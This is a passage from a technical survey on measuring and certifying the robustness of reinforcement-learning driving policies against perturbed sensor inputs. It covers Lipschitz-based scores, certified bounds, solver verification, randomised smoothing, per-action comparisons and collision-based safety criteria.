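Now take a second network that gives the same five Q-values in the same state but reacts differently to errors in its input. Suppose its gaps have the following constants under the ℓ∞ norm:

| Rival action | Gap to SLOWER | Lipschitz constant | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDLE | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| LANE_LEFT | 0.9 | 18 | 0.05 |
| FASTER | 3.0 | 10 | 0.30 |
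| LANE_RIGHT | 4.0 | 10 | 0.40 |

The smallest ratio is 0.05, so the policy still chooses SLOWER under any perturbation that changes every position by less than 5 m and every speed by less than 1 m/s. IDLE has the second-highest Q-value, but LANE_LEFT has the smaller ratio because its gap can close 4.5 times as fast. A tester who checked only IDLE would have reported 0.15. If the gaps close linearly at these rates, the decision changes to LANE_LEFT at 0.05. If the network is nonlinear, the change may require a larger perturbation, since each ratio is only a lower bound.

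The row for FASTER shows that no perturbation below 0.30 can lift it above SLOWER, so making the policy accelerate into the car ahead takes a much larger perturbation than changing its decision at all. This number may be more relevant to a validator concerned about collisions.

The argument depends on constants that hold only within the distance $R$. If $R$ is 0.2, it rules out a switch to FASTER only for changes to the input of up to 0.2. A larger $R$ covers larger changes but may include steeper parts of the network, which raises $L_a$ and lowers the bound.

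The larger difficulty is that Yang and colleagues cannot compute $L_a$ directly. It is the largest size of the gap's gradient anywhere within $R$, measured in a matching norm (under ℓ∞, the sum of the absolute slopes). They estimate it by drawing batches of random points around $x$, computing the gradient's size at each point and keeping the largest value from each batch. They then fit a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to these values and use the upper end of that distribution as the estimate.

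The theorem is proven, but the computed score is an estimate because its constant comes from samples. If the samples miss a small steep region and the true constant for LANE_LEFT is 30 instead of 18, the guaranteed distance falls from 0.05 to 0.03. The reported 0.05 would then not be a lower bound, and it would not be an upper bound either, because no attack has succeeded at that distance.

Yang and colleagues tried the score on CartPole, a simple task in which the policy balances a pole on a cart. They compared a DQN with a network of their own that learns to recognise disturbed observations, and also recorded how often each chose the action it would have chosen on clean input. The table gives the results for adversarial disturbances:

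| Share of observations disturbed | DQN score | DQN same action | Their network's score | Their network, same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.169 | 62% | 0.248 | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.171 | 10% | 0.236 | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.052 | 1% | 0.230 | 98.1% |

The score ranks the two networks correctly. But between the first two rows, the DQN's score barely changes while its agreement with the clean decisions drops sharply, so a good average score is a weak guide to behaviour under attack. The 10% agreement is also hard to explain. Each input to the policy stacks four observations, so if one observation in five is disturbed, about 41% of the inputs contain no disturbance and should give the same action.

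### Certified bounds on Q-values

Calculating with the network's weights instead of sampling can certify that a decision is robust. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with a range for each input, such as 25 to 35 m for the gap, and propagate these ranges through the network layer by layer.

The difficult step is the ReLU, the unit most of these networks are built from. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the range of inputs to a ReLU is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is linear over that range and the calculation loses no precision. If the range runs from −1 to 3, the unit's graph bends within it, and the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope 3/4. At an input of −1, the lower line gives −0.75, although the ReLU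 outputs 0. Each such unit adds some slack to the calculated range, which carries through to later layers.

With every kink replaced by straight lines, the Q-value of each action has a lower bound that is linear in the inputs, with slopes $A_i$ and a constant $\Gamma$. The worst case over the whole budget then takes one line to compute:

$$Q_l(x,a) = \sum_i A_i x_i + \Gamma - \sum_i \varepsilon_i |A_i|$$

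Everett and colleagues suggest setting each input's budget $\varepsilon_i$ to twice the standard deviation from the sensor's datasheet, which covers about 95% of the errors if they follow a bell curve. An upper bound on the error can also serve as the budget.

A tester can certify a decision by checking that the lower bound of the chosen action's value exceeds the upper bound of every rival's, but this test is often too strict. If SLOWER can range from 7.6 to 8.3 within the budget and IDLE from 7.1 to 7.7, the ranges overlap, yet the two values may rise and fall together and never cross. It is better to treat the gap between the two values as the network's output and bound it directly. If the gap stays between 0.2 and 0.9, the decision is certified. The largest budget for which this works is a lower bound on decision robustness.

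Everett and colleagues use the bounds to choose an action rather than to evaluate one already chosen. Their method, CARRL, picks the action with the highest lower bound and reports the most value this choice could lose compared with the best action for the true state. If SLOWER is worth at least 7.1 over the whole budget and no action is worth more than 8.6, choosing SLOWER loses at most 1.5. They also call this limit on the loss a certificate, but it does not show that the decision stays the same.

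CARRL was tested on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid another moving agent by choosing among 11 changes of heading. The network had two layers of 64 units. A decision took 1.85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor with bounds and 0.30 milliseconds without them. The bounds were tight for small budgets and loose for large ones. In one case with a large budget, the lowest Q-value found by dense sampling was 0.30, while the certified bound was 0.16. For budgets below 0.1, a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time, so the looser bounds rarely affected the choice of action in that range.

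These bounds apply to the network's estimates of future reward, which may be wrong. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the correct Q-values, but acknowledge that in practice it doesn't quite find them. The badly trained policy that gave FASTER a Q-value of 9.5 could therefore receive a valid robustness certificate for an action that would hit the car in front.

### Exact answers from solvers

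Solver-based verification can give a definite answer when bounds are too loose to do so. The tester writes constraints that describe the permitted inputs, the network and the outcome to rule out, and a solver searches for an input that satisfies all of them. If it finds one, the result is SAT and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the result is UNSAT, and the outcome is ruled out for every permitted input.

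The encoding gives each ReLU a switch that is either on, so the output equals the input, or off, so the output is zero. For any fixed setting of the switches, the network is linear and easy to analyse. Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues explain in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* that a tool called MIPVerify not only checks whether a property holds but also finds the minimum distance between the original input and one that breaks the property. For a policy's choice of action, this minimum distance is the decision robustness, with no gap between its upper and lower bounds.

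### The parking agent in CARLA

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied the solver Marabou to a driving policy. Their agent parks a simulated Audi in CARLA and succeeds in 96% of attempts. It receives 61 laser-scanner distances and some signals from the car, stacked over five time steps, and it outputs throttle, brake, steering and a choice between forward and reverse.

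The validation uses one recorded moment from each of three successful parking manoeuvres and defines two dangerous kinds of output for each moment, which gives six properties. Throttle and steering have a maximum value of 1, which for steering means 35°. All six properties also require the brake to be practically off.

| Scenario | Nearby cars | Dangerous outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | One on each side of the parking space | Forward, throttle at least 0.9, steering at least 0.75 to the left or to the right |
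| B | One behind | Reverse, throttle 0.05 to 0.5, or at least 0.75 |
| C | Two on the left | Throttle at least 0.25, with steering at least 0.75 to the left in forward gear or to the right in reverse |

Marabou returned UNSAT for all six. However, the inputs were fixed at the recorded values, so running the network once on each of the three inputs would have given the same answers. A solver is worth using when the inputs can vary over a range, but Bellotti and colleagues leave that to future work. The properties also allow some unsafe actions. In scenario B, reversing towards the car behind with a throttle of 0.6 breaks neither rule.

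The robustness tests added noise to the laser distances. Gaussian noise was increased in steps until its standard deviation exceeded 1, on a scale where clean readings run from −1 to 1. Pixel noise replaced a growing share of the readings with false ones in that range, as raindrops or a dead sensor element might. Each test was run 1,000 times to count how often the dangerous output appeared. In scenario A, Gaussian noise produced that output, a hard left turn at near-full throttle, in up to 11% of runs. Under heavier noise, the car often stood still.

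Those percentages are estimates from sampling, even though a formal solver checked each run. With 1,000 runs, the 11% figure is accurate to about two percentage points for that noise, but it doesn't bound the smallest harmful error. A certificate would require a range for each of the 305 stacked laser readings and an UNSAT result from the solver when all the readings can vary within their ranges at once.

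### CROP: certifying an averaged policy

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) changes the policy to make it easier to certify, without examining the network's interior. Before each decision, the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of its observation, averages the resulting Q-values, and picks the action with the highest average $\tilde Q$. Averaging smooths out sharp local changes, so $\tilde Q$ can't change quickly with the observation, even if the original network's Q-values do.

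If the Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(x,a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(x,a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

changes the averaged policy's decision. Here $a_1$ is the best action, $a_2$ is the second best, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The formula treats all rivals alike, so the second-best action always sets the limit, unlike in CLEVER-Q.

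Suppose the averages in the running example are 8.0 for SLOWER and 7.4 for IDLE, on a range from 0 to 10, with $\sigma = 0.05$. The radius is then 0.025 × (0.842 − 0.643), or about 0.005, which corresponds to half a metre if the whole error is in the gap.

The averages are estimated from samples, so the certificate must allow for sampling error. With 10,000 samples and a 5% error rate, as in CROP, each average in this example could be off by 0.12. Using 7.88 for SLOWER and 7.52 for IDLE therefore reduces the radius to 0.003, or 30 cm. If SLOWER led by less than 0.24, there would be no certificate.

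A larger $\sigma$ scales up the radius, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ the policy would average over errors of 50 m in the gap, which would probably make its five Q-values almost equal. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend tuning $\sigma$ for each task and training method.

A CROP certificate is also probabilistic. If it holds with 95% confidence for each decision and the sampling is independent, the certificates for all 30 decisions of a drive hold together with a confidence of only 0.95³⁰, about 21%. Lowering the error rate per decision to 0.1% raises this to 97% and widens the allowance only from 0.12 to 0.19. Speed is a more serious obstacle, because the 10,000 passes took between 2 and 9 seconds per state on the GPU machines used for CROP, while highway-env requires a decision every second. Skipping the averaging would save time but lose the guarantee, which covers only the averaged policy.

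The experiments include a motorway task, a faster version of the highway-env task with the same table of 25 numbers and five actions. CROP certified policies from nine methods over ten drives of up to 30 decisions each, with $\sigma$ between 0.005 and 1.0. CARRL did best when $\sigma$ was small. A policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, which penalises changes of action under PGD perturbations, kept its decisions consistent over the widest range of $\sigma$.

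In the video game Pong, the certified radius was large while the ball flew towards the policy's paddle, when every move mattered, and small just after the serve, when the policy had nothing urgent to do. The actions have nearly equal values in those idle moments, so even a slight perturbation can change which one the policy chooses. A driving policy on an empty road could show the same pattern, with fragile decisions where a mistake would do no harm.

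### Steering and acceleration

A policy that outputs a steering angle changes its output slightly under almost any perturbation, so the smallest perturbation that changes the action would be close to zero everywhere. The useful question is how far the output can move within the budget:

$$D_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} |\pi(x+\delta) - \pi(x)|$$

The bounds are reversed here, so an attack gives a lower bound on how far the steering can move, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If the tester sets a tolerance for the change in steering, they can measure the smallest perturbation that exceeds it, which is analogous to decision robustness.

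Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derive such a tolerance from the geometry of the lane. A steering error $\Delta$ (in radians) that lasts for $T$ seconds carries a car with wheelbase $\ell$ and speed $v$ sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2\ell}\,\Delta$$

Their simulated Tesla has 0.668 m to spare on each side of its lane and drives at 8.9 m/s. They fitted $T$ to the car's behaviour on one CARLA road, and their result implies a value of about 1.85 seconds. The steering can then be off by up to 0.84°. At the 25 m/s of the running example, the tolerance would be only 0.11°, because it shrinks with the square of the speed. An acceleration error shifts the car by $\tfrac12 T^2$ times the error, so accelerating by 1 m/s² too much for 1.85 seconds moves it 1.7 m too far forward.

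Ghalan and colleagues then calculated bounds on the steering of four small networks that drive from camera images. The networks had learned by imitating a conventional controller, but the calculation uses only their weights and would work equally well on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers rendered each view of the road twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and allowed any blend of the two images, so that only the strength of the blend varies instead of thousands of separate pixel values.

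In one case, a policy passed when the bound was computed only at the rendered conditions, although its worst steering error occurred at an intermediate strength. On one road, the calculation covered 133 views in minutes on a single GPU. The reported comparison is with the 10¹³³ combinations that ten strengths per view would produce, but this overstates the method's advantage. Because the bound treats each view separately, a tester could sample the same ten strengths with 1,330 images, though this would leave gaps between the strengths. A blend of a clear and a foggy image is also not quite what a camera would record in half the fog.

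### What limits exact methods

The number of switch settings a solver may have to consider doubles with every ReLU. A network with two layers of 64 units, like the one in the collision-avoidance test, has 2¹²⁸ settings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers rule out most of these without trying them, especially when the budget is so small that few ReLUs can switch. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Ghalan and colleagues relied on bounds for their networks, which had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs.

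A common compromise is to split the set of permitted inputs into smaller pieces and bound each one separately, because smaller ranges give tighter bounds. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes how current tools such as α,β-CROWN combine this splitting with linear bounds, and notes that the number of pieces can also grow exponentially. Halving each of the 25 inputs of the highway-env table once gives 33 million pieces, and doing the same for a camera image is infeasible. The steering study has only a single blend strength to split, so dividing it into a hundred pieces takes a hundred times the computation.

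The looseness of a bound depends on the network's shape as well as its size. Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower ones with the same number of ReLUs, because slack accumulates from layer to layer. When a bound is too loose to certify a decision, the tester still doesn't know whether the decision is fragile, because the true robustness may be ten times the certified value.

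When testers cannot guarantee a safe action for every input in a region, they can instead bound the probability of an unsafe action, using methods that Marzari and colleagues describe. This bound is more useful for ordinary sensor noise than for attacks, because an attacker will look for the rare unsafe inputs that it allows.

Ibn Khedher and colleagues advise industrial users to try formal verification first, to use adversarial attacks if the model or its input is too large, and to retrain the model if the attacks succeed. This advice is practical, but switching to attacks replaces a lower bound on robustness with an upper one. For a small policy that reads a table of vehicles, a tester may get both bounds and can see how far apart they are. For a policy that drives from full camera images, the tester will usually get only attack results, and will have no bound at all if every attack fails.

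## Comparing robustness between actions

A small sensor error may rarely change a policy's decision to brake but often change its decision to switch lanes. An average over all decisions hides this difference. Per-action robustness is the distribution of decision robustness over the states in which the policy chose a given action. For a policy with the five highway-env manoeuvres, this gives five distributions, one for each action, such as SLOWER or IDLE.

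### From recorded drives to distributions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy without perturbations and save each observation, the action chosen and the traffic conditions.
2. Group the saved observations by chosen action.
3. Measure the decision robustness of every observation, using the same norm, input scale and method throughout.
4. Compare the distributions, with intervals for the differences.

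The third step matters because a tester who attacks the SLOWER decisions and certifies the IDLE decisions would be comparing upper bounds with lower bounds, and could find a difference that comes entirely from the methods. Some attacks will fail even at the largest budget, and dropping those decisions makes the group look more fragile than it is. Keeping them as "above the budget" and reporting the median avoids this, and the median remains known as long as fewer than half of the attacks fail.

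Two actions can have the same mean robustness even when a small perturbation can change many more decisions for one than for the other. For example, if half of a policy's SLOWER decisions have a robustness of 0.01 and half 0.19, while every IDLE decision has 0.10, both means are 0.10. But a perturbation of 0.02, or 2 m in the gap, can change half of the SLOWER decisions and none of the IDLE ones.

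Successive decisions in a drive resemble each other, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent can be too narrow. Suppose a tester records 200 SLOWER decisions whose robustness has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for their mean would be about ±0.007. If they come from 20 episodes of braking, each with ten nearly identical decisions, the interval is closer to ±0.022. A simple remedy is to resample whole drives, drawing as many as were recorded, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the difference between the two actions. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

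### What a difference might reveal

CLEVER-Q is a ratio, so SLOWER could be fragile either because its Q-value is only slightly higher than those of the other actions or because input errors shrink that difference quickly. A small difference would be unsurprising in highway-env, which rewards speed, because braking gives up a guaranteed immediate reward to avoid a collision that may not happen.

An action may also be fragile because the policy rarely tried it in training, so its Q-value was learned from few updates. Retraining the policy with different random seeds helps to check this. Toadere (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, trained each highway-env policy with five seeds, though to compare policies rather than actions. If LANE_RIGHT is the most fragile action under one seed and FASTER under the next, the weakness is probably an accident of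 training. If SLOWER is the most fragile under all five, the reward or the task is a more likely cause.

Some differences in robustness are meaningless because two actions have the same effect. In the leftmost lane, LANE_LEFT does the same as IDLE, so a well-trained network should give them almost equal Q-values, and a tiny perturbation can change which is higher. IDLE will look fragile in every such state unless the tester first merges equivalent actions.

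### The pooling trap

The worst trap is that a policy chooses different actions in different traffic. Here is an invented example, with the mean robustness of two actions:

| Traffic | IDLE | SLOWER |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Dense | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Both pooled | 0.112 | 0.068 |

SLOWER is more robust than IDLE in both light and dense traffic, but pooling the two conditions reverses the ranking, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because 90% of IDLE decisions occur in light traffic, where all decisions are robust, compared with only 20% of SLOWER decisions. The pooled mean is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.112 for IDLE and 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.068 for SLOWER. A tester who looked only at the pooled means would conclude that SLOWER is the less robust action and might retrain the policy unnecessarily.

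Traffic density affects how well these policies drive. Toadere cites an experiment in which a DQN trained among 40 vehicles succeeded 90% of the time among 20 vehicles and 61% of the time among 80. Success rate measures driving performance, not decision robustness, but the result makes density an obvious condition to control for.

The tester can correct this by comparing actions within matched states. If light and dense traffic get equal weight for both actions, IDLE averages 0.08 and SLOWER 0.095, which restores the correct order. The tester may also need to match states by speed, lane and the number of nearby vehicles.

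A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value chooses only one action in each state, so testers have to compare actions across different states. Matching those states too closely limits how robust either action can appear. Suppose the policy brakes at a gap of 30 m and stays idle at 32 m, with everything else equal. An error of 2 m is enough to change either decision, so neither can have a robustness above 0.02. A closer match lowers this limit, regardless of how the policy behaves in other states. Testers should therefore match states on broad conditions and let the rest of the observation vary.

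Matching also splits the data, which can leave too few examples of rare actions. If LANE_RIGHT makes up 0.5% of decisions, 100 drives of 40 decisions yield about 20 examples. Even if all 20 were independent and no perturbation within the budget changed any of them, the true share of fragile LANE_RIGHT decisions could be as high as 14%. The tester can run more drives, or start simulations in states where the policy tends to choose LANE_RIGHT. States collected the second way are not a fair sample of ordinary driving, so they belong in a separate comparison. An action that the policy never chose has no distribution, although perturbations may still cause the policy to choose it.

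### Which action replaces which

Per-action robustness measures how easily a decision changes, but not which action replaces it. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that classifies traffic lights, where mistaking green for red, or red for green, may be intolerable, while mistaking green for yellow may be acceptable. For a driving policy, a tester can record these changes in a table with a row for each chosen action and a column for each replacement. Each entry is the share of that row's decisions that a perturbation within the budget can change to that column's action.

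The table's entries depend on the type of attack. An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the policy chooses any action other than its original one. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe an untargeted attack that follows the gradient that lowers the score of the chosen action and raises the scores of all the others together. This attack adds at most one replacement action per state to the table, usually one that was easy to reach. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that such attacks lead to a worse action but not necessarily the worst one. In its video game example, the best action is to stay and shoot, and the worst is to stay without shooting, which can kill the player.

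A targeted attack tries to change the decision to one specific action, so the tester runs it once for each rival action. In the earlier example, the network's SLOWER decision had bounds of 0.05 against LANE_LEFT, 0.15 against IDLE and 0.30 against FASTER. If those bounds are exact, an untargeted search for the smallest perturbation records only LANE_LEFT. Targeted attacks with a budget of 0.2 also show that IDLE can overtake SLOWER and that FASTER cannot. One decision can appear in several columns, so a row may add up to more than 100%. These distances all start from the same state, so they can be compared without matching states.

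A rival action can score higher than the original action without replacing it. A perturbation that lifts IDLE above SLOWER may lift LANE_LEFT higher still, in which case the car changes lane. Gopinath and colleagues point out the resulting asymmetry in their own method. If a solver proves that a rival never scores above the original action, that replacement is ruled out, but if it finds an input where the rival does, the tester must still check which action scored highest.

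A table of results is harder to interpret when the attacker selects both which action to target and when to attack. The attacker in *Less is More* is a trained network that receives the driving policy's intended action, then selects whether to attack and which "lure" action to induce. A count of its successes would partly reflect which actions it selected. If FASTER rarely appeared, the policy might be resistant to it, or the attacker might have found a better way to cause a crash.

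Gopinath and colleagues applied targeted checks to ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to help drones avoid other aircraft. Its network resembles a driving policy because it scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. They grouped 2.7 million labelled inputs into clusters that shared the same correct advisory. For each of the 40 densest clusters, they used a solver to check whether any other advisory could outscore the correct one, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

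In 18 clusters, the solver ruled out all four replacements. In nine more it ruled out some and ran out of time on the rest, and in three it reached no answer. It found counterexamples in six clusters, and in four of these some remained after the researchers restricted the search to inputs that the system's developers considered plausible. The published counts leave four of the 40 clusters unexplained. Experts on the system regarded the four examples shown in the paper as border cases of little importance, even though three of them swap a strong turn for a strong turn in the opposite direction.

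### Weighting the replacements

A change from SLOWER to FASTER behind a slower car matters more than a change from IDLE to SLOWER. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, provide a way to count this for image classifiers. They assign a cost $C_{jk}$ to each change from class $j$ to class $k$, and set it to zero if the change doesn't matter. With actions in place of classes, their robust cost becomes

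$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{a' \neq a_i} C_{a_i a'}\; r_i(a')$$

where $a_i$ is the action chosen in state $i$, and $N$ counts the decisions with at least one costly replacement. In Zhang and Evans's version, $r_i(a')$ is 0 if a certificate rules out the change to $a'$ and 1 otherwise, so the result can overstate the true cost. A tester who sets $r_i(a')$ to 1 only when an attack succeeds may understate it.

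The following invented table gives the success rates of targeted attacks on two actions, with the weight of each replacement in brackets:

| Chosen action | to SLOWER | to IDLE | to FASTER | to LANE_LEFT | to LANE_RIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOWER | – | 30% (4) | 4% (10) | 18% (3) | 2% (3) |
| IDLE | 25% (1) | – | 20% (4) | 15% (3) | 10% (3) |

Attacks succeed 70 times per 100 IDLE decisions and 54 times per 100 SLOWER decisions. SLOWER still has the higher robust cost, at 2.2 compared with 1.8 for IDLE, mostly because attacks often replace SLOWER with IDLE and that replacement has a fairly high weight of 4. The weight is a judgement, and if it were below about 2.7, IDLE would have the higher robust cost. Testers should therefore publish the unweighted table as well.

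The formula also adds up every replacement an attack can reach, although the car can take only one action at a time. For a worst-case assessment, counting only the most harmful reachable replacement in each state would make more sense.

Zhang and Evans tested their method on handwritten digits and small photographs, for which they had to invent the costs. In driving, the costs are real but vary with the state, as the experts' judgments of the aircraft examples suggest. For example, changing SLOWER to FASTER on an empty road may do no harm. Driving states also have no correct label to start from, so if the policy was wrong to choose FASTER, a perturbation that makes it brake is an improvement. Fixed weights are therefore only a rough guide until the tester has a criterion for which decisions are unsafe.

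Certificates can also focus on the action changes that matter. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) combines a cost matrix with the kind of noise averaging that CROP applies to policies. In the running example, IDLE limited CROP's radius to about 0.005, but a radius can be calculated in the same way for any single alternative action. If the averaged Q-value of FASTER is 5.0, using it instead of IDLE's gives a radius of 0.025 × (0.842 − 0), or 0.021, before allowing for sampling error. An error of half a metre in the gap might make the policy stop braking, but FASTER's averaged Q-value could not exceed SLOWER's until the error was more than about 2 m.

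*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) builds the tolerance for harmless changes into the network. Its networks certify in a single pass that an aircraft advisory can change only in permitted ways, a check that takes solvers hours. For input changes of up to 0.01, about 75% of test inputs were correctly classified and certified. The real ACAS Xu data is not public, so the test inputs were random points labelled by another network, and the figure may not hold for actual encounters.

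### Continuous commands

A policy that outputs steering and throttle has no ready-made groups to compare. A tester can divide the commands into ranges such as hard braking, gentle braking and acceleration, but the borders are arbitrary. If hard braking starts at −0.5, a change from −0.51 to −0.49 counts as a replacement although the driver would not notice it. It is safer to use the ranges only to sort the original decisions, and then to measure how far a perturbation can move the command in each direction:

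$$D^{+}_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[\pi(x+\delta)-\pi(x)\big], \qquad D^{-}_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[\pi(x)-\pi(x+\delta)\big]$$

For a braking decision, $D^{+}$ is how much an error can reduce the braking. When the car is already at full throttle, $D^{+}$ is zero because the throttle cannot increase any further, so the zero does not show that the policy is robust.

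Buddareddygari and colleagues measured the effect of their roadside pattern as the mean squared difference between the actions in a drive with the pattern and a drive without it. Squaring removes the direction of the difference, so too much braking counts the same as too little. Once the car's position differs between the two drives, the measure also compares actions taken at different places on the track. Feeding the policy clean and perturbed versions of the same recorded observation avoids this second problem.

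*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that small changes in a command may be harmful, because the effects of a slight change in acceleration often appear only later.

Dividing the controls into discrete options before training doesn't remove the difficulty. Sozuduz (2023), in *Effects of action space discretization and DQN extensions on algorithm robustness*, found that discretisation made DQN policies in CARLA drive more consistently but reduced their robustness, measured as performance across different simulated towns. The result is tentative because the test used one random seed and ten drives per town. Decision robustness is also hard to compare between such policies because coarse steps inflate it, as they did for He and Mori's racing driver.

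### What driving studies report

Driving studies usually report one figure for each policy and perturbation budget. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* reports success rates this way, and *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* reports mean reward and collision rate. No published driving study appears to give a full distribution of robustness for each action or a complete table of replacements.

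The group at IRT SystemX does not report robustness by action either. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier, who worked at or with the institute, report reward in highway-env by size of disturbance. They recognise that counting changed decisions has limits, since an attack may lead to a "good and safe" state where any action is acceptable. IRT SystemX's *Evaluating the robustness of driving models for the autonomous vehicle* (2025) mentions a set of performance and safety indicators for the institute's Robust AI toolkit but gives no figures by action. Wu and colleagues presumably had the data to compare actions from certifying policies with CROP, but they present their results by time step and training method.

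Zhang, Lashgarian Azad and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, came close to measuring how often an attack can change each of the other actions to FASTER. They attacked a highway-env DQN at every step to make it accelerate, and a policy with continuous commands to make it turn right at full throttle. The attack had no access to the networks' gradients, so it estimated them from the outputs. Perturbations reached about 0.2, or 20 m of distance on the study's scale. Over 100 drives, the DQN's mean reward fell from 311 to 108 and the other policy's from 233 to 45. But the study doesn't report how often SLOWER, IDLE or a lane change was replaced by FASTER. Even an overall success rate would have needed a breakdown by original action, because the attack changed nothing when the DQN would have accelerated anyway.

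Bellotti and colleagues came closest to a breakdown by action in their noise tests on the parking agent in CARLA, where they counted each of the six dangerous outputs separately. These results amount to three rows of the table, with one recorded state each. Between two cars, the agent was more resistant to a hard right turn at near-full throttle than to the same turn to the left. The study does not report what the agent chose in these states without noise, so it is unclear which actions the dangerous outputs replaced.

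Most dangerous outputs became more common as noise increased, then less common as it increased further. The share of hard left turns, for example, rose until the Gaussian noise reached an intensity of 0.6, or until false values had replaced 40% of the readings, and then fell as the car stood still more often. Testing only at the highest noise level would therefore have missed the worst results.

Bellotti and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for collisions taught the agent to move only when it was safe, although it had never trained with such noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation above 1 pushes many readings outside the range the agent saw in training, so a simpler possible explanation is that the network happens to output little throttle for such inputs. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since false values that stayed within the normal range never stopped the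 car in more than 60% of runs. Adding the same noise in an empty car park could test it. If the car stood still just as often there, it would be reacting to the noise rather than to danger.

Stopping is a good outcome in a car park, where the system can ask the driver to take over. On the motorway in the running example, a policy that braked to a halt in response to bad readings would score well on every count of dangerous acceleration, but it would leave a stationary car in a lane where others are travelling at 25 m/s.

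## What makes a decision safe or unsafe

A tester has to choose a safety criterion before checking whether robust decisions are safe, because a needless stop on the motorway may be safe by one criterion and unsafe by another. The criterion must not depend on the policy's own estimates. If the tester judged safety by Q-values, the badly trained policy that strongly prefers FASTER behind a slower car would count as both robust and safe.

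A decision is unsafe if it leads to a collision, or an unacceptable risk of one, when a safer action was available. A crash is easy to observe, but it is much harder to establish whether a safer action was available, because that requires finding out what the other actions would have led to.

### Collisions within a fixed horizon

Under the simplest criterion, a decision is unsafe if a collision follows within $H$ seconds. The simulator reports collisions, so the tester only has to pick $H$. Suppose the policy in the running example chooses IDLE and neither car changes speed afterwards. The cars collide after six seconds, so the decision is safe with $H = 4$ and unsafe with $H = 10$.

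A longer horizon $H$ labels more bad decisions unsafe, but also some good ones. If the policy brakes correctly, then speeds up again and hits the car ahead eight seconds later, the braking counts as unsafe with $H = 10$. A reckless lane change, meanwhile, counts as safe if the driver behind happens to brake in time. The criterion also produces few unsafe labels. If one drive in twenty ends in a crash, with one decision per second, $H = 4$ gives about four unsafe decisions among almost 800.

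### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) gives a value without waiting for a crash. Hayward introduced it in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). It is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f} \qquad \text{if } v_r > v_f$$

Here $d$ is the gap, $v_r$ the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. In the running example, TTC is 30/5 = 6 seconds.

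Labelling a decision safe or unsafe also requires a threshold. *AgentDrive* (2026), a dataset of driving scenarios written by a language model, uses 0.5 seconds for unsafe events and 1 second for near misses. By that standard, six seconds is well within the safe range.

TTC's weak point is that it assumes constant speed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that TTC can underestimate the risk when cars brake or accelerate. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the policy does nothing, the collision comes after 2.2 seconds instead of six. TTC also misses tailgating, because a car 2 m behind another at the same speed isn't closing the gap and so has no TTC.

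*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) deals with tailgating by adding a minimum gap. Its safety check accepts an action from the Q-learning driver only if the gap would still exceed this minimum after a set number of seconds at the current closing speed.

Danger can also be measured by how hard the rear car must brake to avoid a collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, gives the required deceleration behind a car at constant speed as $(v_r - v_f)^2 / 2d$, which is 0.42 m/s² in the running example. Dividing this by the strongest braking available gives the brake threat number. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision. With 8 m/s² available, the running example scores 0.05, so this measure, like TTC, indicates little danger.

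### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

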